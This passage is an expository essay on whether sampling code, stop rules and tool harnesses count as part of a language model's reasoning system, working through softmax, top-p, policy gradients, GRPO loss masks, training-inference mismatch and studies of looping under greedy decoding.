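# Reinforcement learning, decoders and harnesses: does mutual adaptation make control code part of an AI reasoning system?

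## What is the argument, and what does it say is one system?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Developers make these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Many reasoning models also use tools to search the web, run code or read files, and ordinary software carries out these operations.

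A trained network turns text into a long list of numbers and then halts. Other code has to turn the numbers into words, end the text, carry out tool calls and add the results to the network's input. Because that code runs throughout training, the network learns to produce numbers that suit it. Engineers may then tune the code to the network, so that each is adapted to the other. One might conclude that the network and code have become one system, and that the code helps carry out the model's reasoning. That could be a real discovery about these machines, or it could mistake two things that work well together for one thing.

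### One answer, from scores to stop

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a family of reasoning models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI trained them on a text format called harmony, and its guide to the format gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model can call a function that looks up the current weather.

The network receives all of this as one text containing instructions, a description of the available functions, the question, and a marker that opens the model's turn. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. This computation is called a forward pass. (The network actually returns scores for every position in the text, but generation needs only the last set, as the explainer *autoregressive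 text generation* points out.) The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the network turns text into scores, though people also use the word loosely for the whole network.

At this stage there is no next word yet, only scores. Suppose the leading candidates for the first word of the model's reasoning are "Need" with a score of 2, "User" with 1 and "We" with 0, and that everything else scores too low to matter. A formula called softmax turns scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting called the temperature, it reads

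$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the three words get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Changing the temperature changes these probabilities but leaves the weights the same. Lowering it to 0.5 widens the gaps between the scores, and "Need" rises to 0.87. Raising it to 2 narrows the gaps, and "Need" drops to 0.51. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all the probability, which amounts to always choosing the highest score, or greedy choice.

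Softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes the trouble this causes: absurd continuations always keep a little probability, and over a long text some of them come up. Truncation removes them before the draw. The common variant known as top-p, or nucleus sampling, comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). It keeps the smallest set of tokens, $V^{(p)}$, whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold $p$, discards the rest, and divides by the sum $p'$ of what it kept so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

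$$P'(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/p' & \text{if } x \in V^{(p)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "Need" and "User" have a combined probability of 0.91, so the software drops "We" and rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. It then uses a random number to choose between them. If it picks "Need", it appends "Need" to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats the process. The decoder is the procedure that turns scores into one chosen token, using temperature, truncation, and either a random draw or a greedy choice.

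In OpenAI's example, the loop generates one line of reasoning that the model needs the weather function, then a message to that function with "San Francisco" as the location, and finally a special token that marks a tool call. Generation stops there because the surrounding code checks each new token against a short list of tokens that end a run, and the special token is on it. This check is a stop rule, as is a length limit set from outside. The special token has a score like any other token, and the decoder has to draw it, so the end of a message depends on both the weights and the code.

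The harness, which is the software around the network, now takes over. It parses the call, runs the function, returns the result, manages the context (the text that goes into the next forward pass) and ends the run. The function reports sun and a temperature of 20. The harness adds this to the text as a message from the tool, puts the earlier reasoning back in, and restarts generation. The network and decoder then produce a final answer, something like "It is sunny and 20 degrees", and a different special token stops the run. If the user asks a further question, the harness should remove the old reasoning from the text before it calls the network again. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a wrongly formatted prompt can cause cascading generation problems, and at the least makes function calling worse.

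Papers use the word "harness" differently. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four things of a system while the task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a tool interface; context management; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include temperature, sampling strategy and token limits. The narrower use is more helpful for asking what is part of the reasoning system, since the answer may well differ between a random draw during sampling and a weather lookup through a tool. "Control code" can then refer to the decoder, the stop rules and the harness together.

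### What implements what

The claim that control code "helps implement" reasoning depends on what "implement" means. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a widely used definition. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, holds that a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. For example, a simple abstract machine might have rules of the form "in state S, with input I, go to state S′ and give output O′". A physical device implements that machine if its states, inputs and outputs can be mapped to the formal ones so that being in a state that maps to S and receiving an input that maps to I reliably causes the device to enter a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O′. A lucky run of matching states does not count, because the causal link must be reliable. Chalmers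 allows for probabilistic machines, so a device that makes random draws can still implement a computation. He also grants that one object implements many computations at once, and that nothing singles out one of them as *the* computation it performs.

On Chalmers's account, the implementing system consists of the physical parts whose states and transitions jointly carry out a given computation. Which parts those are depends on the computation. If it is the step from a text to a set of scores, the processors that run the network carry it out without the decoder. If it is the whole path from the weather question to the weather answer, the transitions also include drawing tokens, appending them and returning the tool's result, none of which a forward pass performs. Both descriptions are objectively true of the same machines. Chalmers's account alone does not determine which of the two computations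 is the reasoning.

In *Where is it like to be a language model?*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) takes the narrow view that the model is the forward pass. He prints the generation loop as a dozen or so lines of code and argues that every line except the call to the network is "just a normal computer program". He reasons that a forward pass cannot detect whether it is inside a loop, and that a single pass is useful by itself, since people would still consult a model that could answer with only one token.

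Sloan's case is strong against the view that the network needs the loop to compute anything, but weaker as an argument about where reasoning happens. A decoder can be simple and well understood and still be part of a larger system, as a valve can. One-token answers show only that some tasks fit into one pass. The weather question doesn't fit into one pass, because the text lacks the needed fact until the harness adds it.

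Philosophers have a longer list of candidates, but they are answering a different question. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity would have the mind if language models had minds. They review the abstract model, the physical hardware running it, the "virtual instance" (the model as it runs in a single conversation) and the thread that links successive instances. They also report the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that only single forward passes and physical implementations are plausible bearers of consciousness. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. None of these definitions mentions a decoder or a harness. But the question about control code can be answered without a theory of machine minds, just as we can identify which parts of a pocket calculator do its arithmetic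 even though it has no mind.

### The argument in four premises

No author appears to have published the whole argument. What follows is a reconstruction from claims that different people make separately.

1. Training shapes the weights to the control code.
2. Engineers, or automated procedures, shape the control code to the weights.
3. Performance falls when someone replaces either one with a counterpart from elsewhere.
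4. Parts that stand in this relation belong to one system.

The conclusion is that the control code is part of the system that does the reasoning.

The first premise has good support. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *rollout* is one complete training episode, which the network and control code generate together and which is then scored. *Work Agents* (2026) concludes that the training harness shapes the situations a policy learns to handle, even when the algorithm updates only the weights. For example, a model that trains with compressed records of its earlier steps has to learn to look up what the compression removed. The blog post *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) criticizes the same effect from a practitioner's perspective, saying that the big laboratories train their own harness designs into their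 models.

Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, measured the effect in a setting small enough for exact calculation. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, on simple web tasks under six different harnesses, and computed how a perfect policy would rank the available actions under each harness. Training reduced the error between each copy's preferences and the ideal for its own harness by 69% to 90%. When they tested all six trained copies under all six harnesses, the copy trained under a given harness always came closest to that harness's ideal. The study measured distance from ideal preferences, not task success, and the model is tiny by current standards, but the result is very clean evidence that weights can adapt to a particular harness.

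Premise 2 is less well supported. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) notes that training for coding agents typically updates the policy while the harness stays fixed. Co-adaptation requires each component to change to suit the other, and the paper's own method does roughly that. During training, a separate teacher model revises the agent's tools and the small programs that hook into its loop, and keeps a revision only if it raises at least one of two measures of progress without lowering the other. Removing these tools and hooks afterwards lowers performance by up to 7.7 percentage points. The paper concludes that training produces "a model-harness pair". This seems to be the closest anyone comes to the argument's conclusion, but it is a claim about what an engineer should ship, and it leaves open whether the tools and hooks do any of the reasoning.

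Adjusting both the model and the harness also does not guarantee that they fit each other. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, found that naive alternation, training the model, then the harness, then the model again, made the two progressively *less* compatible. The argument requires that the two actually fit each other, not only that each has changed in response to the other.

The most striking result on premise 3 again comes from Mu and colleagues. They took a model that succeeded on 85.0% of tasks and reversed the order in which the harness listed the fields of each observation. The contents, the available actions and the best decision in every situation stayed the same, but success fell to 19.2%. When they instead laid out the menu of actions as a list, success was 86.0%. Changing the harness therefore lowers performance in some cases but not others, and experiments are needed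 to find out which.

The fourth premise is the philosophical one, and it draws on theories of cognitive integration, which concern when a tool counts as part of someone's thinking. Some engineering surveys reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) holds that model and harness "jointly instantiate the functional loop", because the harness determines what input the model gets, what it can do and what persists between steps. Adaptation plays no role in that reason, since a harness the network had never encountered before would carry out the same share of the loop. A defender of the argument must therefore hold either that the control code is a part because of what it does during a run, in which case the training history is at most evidence, or that the history itself matters, in which case premise 4 needs a defence that nobody has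 yet written for this case.

### Dependence, integration, constitution

Much of the argument's appeal probably comes from people confusing one conclusion with another. The weakest conclusion is that changing the control code changes the outputs. Premise 3 establishes this, but the outputs also depend on the electricity supply, so causal dependence alone doesn't make the code part of the reasoning system.

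Functional integration is a stronger relation. Two components are functionally integrated when they work together so closely on a task that neither alone is enough to explain or predict the performance. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this type of claim when it describes the harness as setting the agent's "practical cognitive boundary", since what an agent can know, remember and do depends on the access the harness provides. Integration comes in degrees, and *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) recounts that theorists of distributed cognition often prefer to ask how far a process is spread across person and tool, rather than whether the tool is inside or outside the process.

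Constitution, the strongest of the three, means being part of a process rather than causing, enabling or influencing it from outside. The best-known application of this distinction is the extended-mind thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that a notebook someone consults reliably can be part of that person's remembering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the thesis to language models, where a capacity missing from the bare network may appear once a harness is in place. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) tries to turn the thesis into an engineering test based on speed. Under this test, a memory store inside the agent's own process, which answers in about 100 microseconds, is eligible to be part of the agent's working memory, while a networked store that takes about 110 milliseconds remains an outside tool. The test does not depend on whether the weights and the store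 have adapted to each other.

The weather example shows the difference between causal dependence, functional integration and constitution. The answer depends causally on the weather service, but few people would say that the service did any of the model's reasoning. The code that copies the service's report into the text is functionally integrated with the network at least to some degree, because the network could not use the report without it. The random draw is perhaps the best candidate for a constituent of the reasoning, since the reasoning could not continue without some step from scores to a token. The argument as reconstructed treats all these pieces alike.

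The popular definition of an agent as a model plus a harness makes the harness part of the agent, but it does not show that the harness is part of the reasoning, because an agent can have parts that play no role in its reasoning. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) repeats the definition and fairly points out that "model" and "harness" are both undefined.

### The crossed comparison

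If performance falls after a swap, the weights may fit their old control code and not the new one, or the new code may be worse for any weights. A crossed comparison can distinguish these explanations by testing two sets of weights, each trained with its own control code, under both kinds of code. Biologists use the same design to find out whether populations have adapted to their local habitats. They transplant each population into the other's habitat and look for an interaction between population and habitat, as Kawecki and Ebert explain in a 2004 review.

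Some invented scores show how it works.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 80 | 50 |
| Weights B | 55 | 75 |

Weights A score 30 points lower with code B than with code A, while weights B score 20 points higher. The interaction is the difference between the two drops, 30 − (−20) = 50 points. It suggests adaptation because each set of weights scores higher with its own code than with the other code, and under each kind of code the matching weights score higher than the other set.

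Suppose instead that weights B score 75 under code A and 45 under code B. Both sets of weights lose 30 points when code B replaces code A, so the interaction is 30 − 30 = 0. Code B is a worse harness for both sets of weights, including the set trained with it. Testing only weights A would not distinguish this case from the previous one, because their score drops from 80 to 50 in both.

Mu and colleagues write the return an agent earns under a harness as a ceiling minus a mismatch. The ceiling is the best return any policy could earn under that harness, and the mismatch is the amount this policy loses by its own poor decisions. The harness determines the ceiling, which is the same for every set of weights, so subtracting one set's change in return from another's cancels the ceilings and leaves only differences in mismatch.

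An interaction still does not show where the mismatch came from. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 63 hard command-line tasks under two harnesses, OpenHands and PI, neither of which was made by Anthropic or OpenAI. Claude solved 36 tasks with OpenHands and 19 with PI, while GPT solved 31 and 38. That is an interaction of 38 percentage points, slightly less than in the toy example. The recorded runs suggest a more ordinary explanation. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block a run indefinitely, and GPT usually sets its own limits. A general habit like this can suit a harness even if the model did not learn it there.

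Even where each set of weights performs best with its own harness, the table shows only that the weights and harnesses fit each other. The results would look the same if the weights had adapted to two harnesses that nobody ever changed. Support for premise 2 has to come from holding the weights fixed and observing how people change the code.

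## How do the decoder and the tool loop enter training?

According to premise 1, training adapts the weights to the control code. The decoder and the tools affect the weights in different ways. The training algorithm differentiates a formula that includes the decoder, but it needs only the text the tools returned, not a formula for the tools themselves.

### The gradient of a rollout

In the weather example, a rollout consists of a prompt $x$, the tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$ that the decoder draws, and the tool results $o_1, o_2, \dots$ that the harness inserts between them. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $h_t$ for all the text before token $a_t$, and $c_k$ for the text up to the end of the $k$-th tool call. The probability of the whole rollout $\tau$ is a product:

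$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(x)\,\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\prod_k H(o_k \mid c_k)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. It includes the decoder, because a token's probability depends on the scores, the temperature and the truncation. $H$ is the probability that the harness, and any service behind it, returns a particular result for a particular call. Suppose the model makes the right call with probability 0.8, the weather service replies in time with probability 0.9, and the model then words its answer in a certain way with probability 0.5. That rollout has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36.

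Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the reward $R(\tau)$ of each possible rollout weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Nobody can list every possible rollout, so the algorithm has to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, from a sample. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the estimate from the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient of the sum into an average over rollouts:

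$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log p(x) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_k \log H(o_k \mid c_k)$$

The prompt term and the tool terms contain no weights, so their gradients are zero. What remains is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

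The algorithm runs some rollouts and makes each token of a well-rewarded rollout more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this works even when nobody knows the rules of the environment or can differentiate them. Developers can therefore train a model with a search engine in the loop. The derivation assumes that $H$ contains none of the weights being trained. This assumption fails if the harness calls the same network, for instance to summarise a long context, unless developers freeze the copy that the harness calls.

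$H$ no longer appears in the brackets, but it still affects the average because the harness helps determine which rollouts occur and what rewards they receive. Suppose a model calls a tool with probability $q$ and otherwise answers from memory, where it is right 30% of the time. If the tool is reliable and 90% of answers that use it are right, the expected reward is $0.3 + 0.6q$, and training teaches the model to call the tool more. If the harness corrupts most of the tool's results and only 10% of answers that use the tool are right, the expected reward is $0.3 - 0.2q$, and training from the same starting weights teaches the model to avoid the tool.

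A harness can also determine which situations the weights are trained on. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a version of the gradient for rollouts with several turns, in which each turn's contribution includes the probability that a rollout reaches that turn. If the harness ends every run after four turns, the weights are never trained on a fifth turn.

The decoder is different, because the algorithm has to differentiate its formula. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the derivative for a drawn token $a$ is

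$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\big(\mathbf{1}[i=a] - \pi(i)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=a]$ is 1 for the drawn token and 0 for the others. Take the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "Need", "User" and "We", and suppose the decoder draws "User" in a rollout that earns a reward of 1. At a temperature of 1, the gradient is +0.76 for the score of "User", −0.67 for "Need" and −0.09 for "We". At 0.5 it is +1.77, −1.73 and −0.03. The same draw therefore gives a different lesson at a different temperature. Under greedy choice the top token has probability 1 and small changes in the scores don't alter that, so the gradient is zero and the method learns nothing.

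The asymmetry between the decoder and the tools is real, but it is a feature of the training method. It doesn't settle whether the decoder belongs to the model and the tools do not, or which parts do the reasoning during a run. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts its search engine as part of the environment, but the boundary depends on how one sets up the calculation. The gradient would be the same if one treated the list of scores as the model's action and the random draw as the environment's reply. A cruder algorithm that changed the weights at random and kept the changes that helped would not need the decoder's formula either.

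### GRPO and the loss mask

Multiplying by the raw reward gives noisy updates, so practical algorithms compare each rollout with others. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common choice for reasoning models. It runs a group of $G$ rollouts on the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

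If two of eight rollouts are right, those two each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, whether it is part of an algebra step or a tool call. If all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal.

Generating rollouts is expensive, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update the weights are no longer the ones that produced the data. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability when the decoder drew it:

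$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}$$

The objective multiplies this ratio by the advantage and clips it, so that no token's probability moves too far on the evidence of one batch:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

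With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a good rollout stops improving the objective once the token is 20% more likely than when it was sampled. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The factor $m_{i,t}$ is the loss mask, which is 1 for tokens the decoder drew and 0 for tokens the harness inserted. The derivation requires it because the sum in the gradient covers only the model's own tokens. A stored rollout is one continuous text, so without the mask the software would also train the network to predict search results.

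Jin and colleagues describe the whole loop. The network and decoder produce tokens until they complete a search request, complete an answer or end the text. For a search request, the harness extracts the query, retrieves three passages from a copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the text. If there is neither a request nor an answer, the harness adds a line in the model's voice: "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." Someone reading the transcript could easily mistake that line for the model's reasoning, although it comes from ordinary software. The loop ends when there is an answer or when it reaches a fixed limit on the number of actions.

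*Search-R1* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with and without the mask on retrieved text. The average exact-match score over seven sets of questions was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without. The training algorithm was PPO, which is related to GRPO but uses an extra network to estimate the baseline. Leaving out the mask can do more damage when a model uses several tools. When *Tool-Star* (2025) left it out for a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward quickly collapsed to −1. The paper tentatively suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable than feedback from one.

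Masked text still influences what the network learns. *ReToolSQL* (2026) explains, for a model that queries databases, that the tool output stays visible in the context, so later tokens depend on it, and those tokens enter the loss. The model learns when to look something up and how to use what it finds. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, the weights adapted to the tool loop even though no gradient passed through it. Responses got shorter for about the first 100 training steps and then much longer, as the model learned to search more often.

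### Learning when to stop

Training can raise or lower the score of the special token that ends a message. Software enforces a length limit by cutting the text at, say, 8,000 tokens. Because the limit has no score for training to change, the weights can adapt to it only through its effect on the rewards.

An answer that hits the limit usually lacks a final result, so the checking program can't mark it right. If the developers give it a negative advantage, every token in it becomes less likely, including those that continued the answer where the model could have stopped. Softmax spreads the lost probability over the alternatives, one of which is the stop token. If the developers mask the answer instead, it has no direct effect on the weights.

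In the training run described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the model first learned to fit its answers within the token limit. At the start of training, the limit of 8,000 tokens cut off about 40% of answers. Early in the run, accuracy could rise because fewer answers ran over, and accuracy among the answers that finished in time rose only after about step 100. *PAEC* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the limit cut off about a tenth of answers at first and fewer as training went on.

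*DAPO* (2025), an open training system, penalised truncated answers by default, but its developers worried that this would punish sound reasoning just for being long. They tried masking those answers, and then a penalty graded by length. In experiments on coding models, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that masking more of the truncated answers made outputs grow faster and settle closer to the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking helped less as the limit rose. The benefit had nearly disappeared at 24,000 tokens, and at 32,000 the model trained without masking performed better and produced shorter outputs.

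Limits on tool use can be written into the reward. In *GRASP*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent under a maximum number of turns and gave it a small bonus for each unused turn, but only when its answer was good enough. The harness sets the turn limit, and the limit also appears in the reward formula that training adjusts the weights to maximise.

Stop rules therefore give premise 1 some of its most direct support. But that support is conditional, because two teams using the same limit can train models to stop quite differently, depending on how they treat answers that exceed it.

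### A loop that training leaves alone

A less obvious way decoders can shape weights is by hiding a flaw. For example, a model might sometimes get stuck re-checking its work. After each check, it either leaves the loop and answers or checks again. At a temperature of 1, it leaves with probability 0.4 and checks again with probability 0.6. The run ends after at most ten of these decisions, and the model earns a reward of 1 if it has left the loop by then and 0 otherwise.

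If $p$ is the probability of leaving at each visit, the probability of getting out within ten visits is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. At a temperature of 1 this is $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%. Lower temperatures favour the higher-scoring option, which is to go round again:

$$p_T = \frac{0.4^{1/T}}{0.4^{1/T} + 0.6^{1/T}}$$

| Temperature | Leaves at each visit | Out within ten visits | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
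| 1 | 40.0% | 99.4% | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 30.8% | 97.5% | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 16.5% | 83.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 15.8% | 1.44 |
| Greedy choice | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row. Random sampling at a temperature of 1 almost always gets the model out, while greedy decoding never does.

The last column shows how strongly training would push the weights to fix the problem. It is the rate at which the chance of success rises as the score for leaving rises relative to the score for going round again, which is $10\,p\,(1-p)^{10}/T$. The push is about sixty times as strong at a temperature of 0.1 as at 1. Training would only have to raise the score for leaving slightly above the other score to take greedy choice from 0% to 100% success. At a temperature of 1, the same change would raise the probability of leaving from 0.4 to, say, 0.51, and success from 99.4% to 99.9%, so the incentive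 to make it is weak.

GRPO's grouping makes the signal rarer still. At a temperature of 1, all the rollouts in a group of eight leave the loop about 95% of the time, and such a group provides no training signal about the loop. In the occasional group with one failure, that rollout gets a large negative advantage of −2.65, so there is still a little pressure to fix the loop. Adding a penalty of 0.02 for each extra round would push harder towards leaving than the success reward does. Masking the runs that hit the limit would remove even the rare failures from training.

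Training at a temperature of 1 is ordinary. *ReTool-Video* (2026), for instance, used it to train an agent that answers questions about videos. But the example gives premise 1 only limited support. Although the weights depend on the random draw, training did not adapt them to it. Training left an existing flaw in place because the random draw made the flaw almost harmless.

The crossed comparison from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose another copy trains at a temperature of 0.1 until its probability of leaving, measured at a temperature of 1, is 0.55. It then gets out more than 99.9% of the time at either temperature. The table of results would show an interaction of about 84 points, but the first copy would do no better than the second even under the decoder it trained with. The interaction would arise because the second copy is robust and the first is fragile, without any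 mutual fit.

The example simplifies heavily by using the same probability of leaving at every visit. A real model's context includes its earlier rounds. After three fruitless checks, it may become more likely to stop checking, or the repeated text may make another repetition more likely. Experiments that change the decoder are needed to measure how often real models get stuck like this.

### Storing the sampler's choices

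Truncation causes a different problem, in the calculation of the gradient. The Chinese company DeepSeek described how it handles this problem in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), the technical report on its open model of that name. DeepSeek wanted to use top-p sampling during training so that extremely unlikely tokens would not become training targets.

With a threshold of 0.9, the decoder in the earlier example drops "We" and draws "Need" with probability 0.73. If the trainer ignores the truncation, it computes 0.67 for the same token from the same weights, so the GRPO ratio is 0.91 even though the weights have not been updated. The gap between the two policies can also widen as the weights change. The current policy may give "We" a substantial probability, but the old sampler could never have drawn it there, so no reweighting of the old data can show what would have followed. Importance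 sampling, which corrects data from one distribution to fit another, requires that the old sampler could have produced anything the current policy might.

To address this, DeepSeek records which tokens the truncation removed at each step and removes the same ones when the trainer computes probabilities under the current weights. The company calls this Keep Sampling Mask and reports, without giving figures, that combining it with top-p sampling helps keep the model's language consistent during training.

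A related remedy, Keep Routing, concerns the network itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model can route the same token differently, and the update then changes sub-networks that did not produce the token. DeepSeek therefore stores the routes from sampling and forces the trainer to use them. DeepSeek calls this crucial for stable training and has used it since a model released in March 2025.

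Keep Sampling Mask shows that the gradient calculation has to treat the decoder as part of the policy, and that leaving it out gives the wrong ratio. It does not show a decoder adapting to the weights, because DeepSeek changed the training calculation to match what the decoder had done. Premise 2 would require changes to the decoder itself.

### One set of weights, two engines

The software that generates rollouts (the inference engine) and the software that computes gradients (the training engine) are usually separate programs, each optimised for its own job. They load the same weights and should give every token the same probability, but their probabilities differ slightly. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and the two programs add in different orders. Engineers call this difference in probabilities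 training-inference mismatch.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B working on a competition maths problem. The training and inference engines agree closely on almost every token, but at one point the inference engine produces "that" while the training engine gives the highest probability to a colon followed by a line break. In a separate run with a smaller model, the average difference was tiny, but on a few tokens one engine's probability was nearly three times the other's.

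To test whether such differences cause harm, the researchers built VeXact, an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for bit. It uses the same model implementation and low-level routines, and it fixes the order of additions so that results do not depend on how many other requests the processor is handling. They then trained models with VeXact and with vLLM, a standard inference engine. Their cleanest test used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch, so the data does not go stale.

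With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, the training reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact. In one vLLM setup, the trainer recomputed the old probabilities for the ratio, and the reward dropped to about 0.40, partly recovered, and fell to almost zero after about 1,665 steps. In the other, the trainer used the probabilities that vLLM had recorded, and the reward dropped to about 0.4 but did not collapse further.

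In all of these comparisons, the failure happens during training. None of them shows a finished model that worked well and then broke when it was given a new decoder. The falling training reward was earned by rollouts on vLLM, the engine that had generated all the training data, so the weights got worse at working with the engine they were training with. This fits poorly with premise 3, in which weights do well with their own control code and badly with someone else's. It also counts against simply inferring that weights and control code fit together because they were trained together.

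Neither recomputing nor recording the old probabilities solved the problem. Recomputed probabilities differ from those the decoder used, which skews the updates, most of all for tokens with negative advantages. Recorded probabilities fix the denominator of the ratio, but the trainer still computes the gradient from its own slightly different version of the policy. In a check over the first ten training steps, 17.3% of the changes in token probability had the opposite sign to the advantage, whereas none did with VeXact.

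The same pattern appeared with a small Llama model and with other random seeds, though all the main experiments used mathematics. Corrections can recover most of the loss. vLLM came close to VeXact when training limited the weight of individual tokens on which the engines disagreed and discarded whole rollouts with too much accumulated disagreement.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the limits are hard to choose. In principle, multiplying each token's gradient by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities corrects that token exactly. But a few extreme disagreements then dominate the update, especially in mixture-of-experts models, where the engines may route a token to different experts. The ratio also depends on the model's confidence. If the inference engine's odds against a token are three times the trainer's,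 the weight is 1.02 when the trainer's probability is 0.99 and 2.8 when it is 0.1. A single cap on all weights therefore mostly affects uncertain tokens. Yu and colleagues use a cap that tightens as confidence rises, which gave the best average score on all three mixture-of-experts models they tried.

Sources disagree somewhat about the underlying cause. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as an optimisation problem that grows as training becomes unstable, and reports that lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly lengthen keeps both the training and the mismatch under control. The two accounts are partly compatible, since small numerical differences could start a decline that noisy updates then make worse. But the REINFORCE runs with vLLM and VeXact differed only in the mismatch, so numerical differences must be at least part of the cause there.

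## What happens when the decoder is changed?

Premise 3 is about models that have finished training. If training has fitted the weights to one way of choosing tokens, a model should do worse when researchers change the temperature, truncation or stop rule but not the weights. Researchers have run this test many times because it often requires changing only one number.

### Loops under greedy choice

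Developers of open reasoning models mostly advise users to keep the temperature well above zero. At low temperatures the models tend to repeat the same text until they hit the length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They gave nine open models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and drew 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared in it at least 20 times.

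Most of these models learned by distillation, in which a student model trains to imitate a stronger teacher's text. The table gives the looping rates under greedy decoding.

| Model | How it learned to reason | Answers that loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
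| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | imitating QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | imitating QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | imitating OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | the same, then reinforcement learning | 45% |

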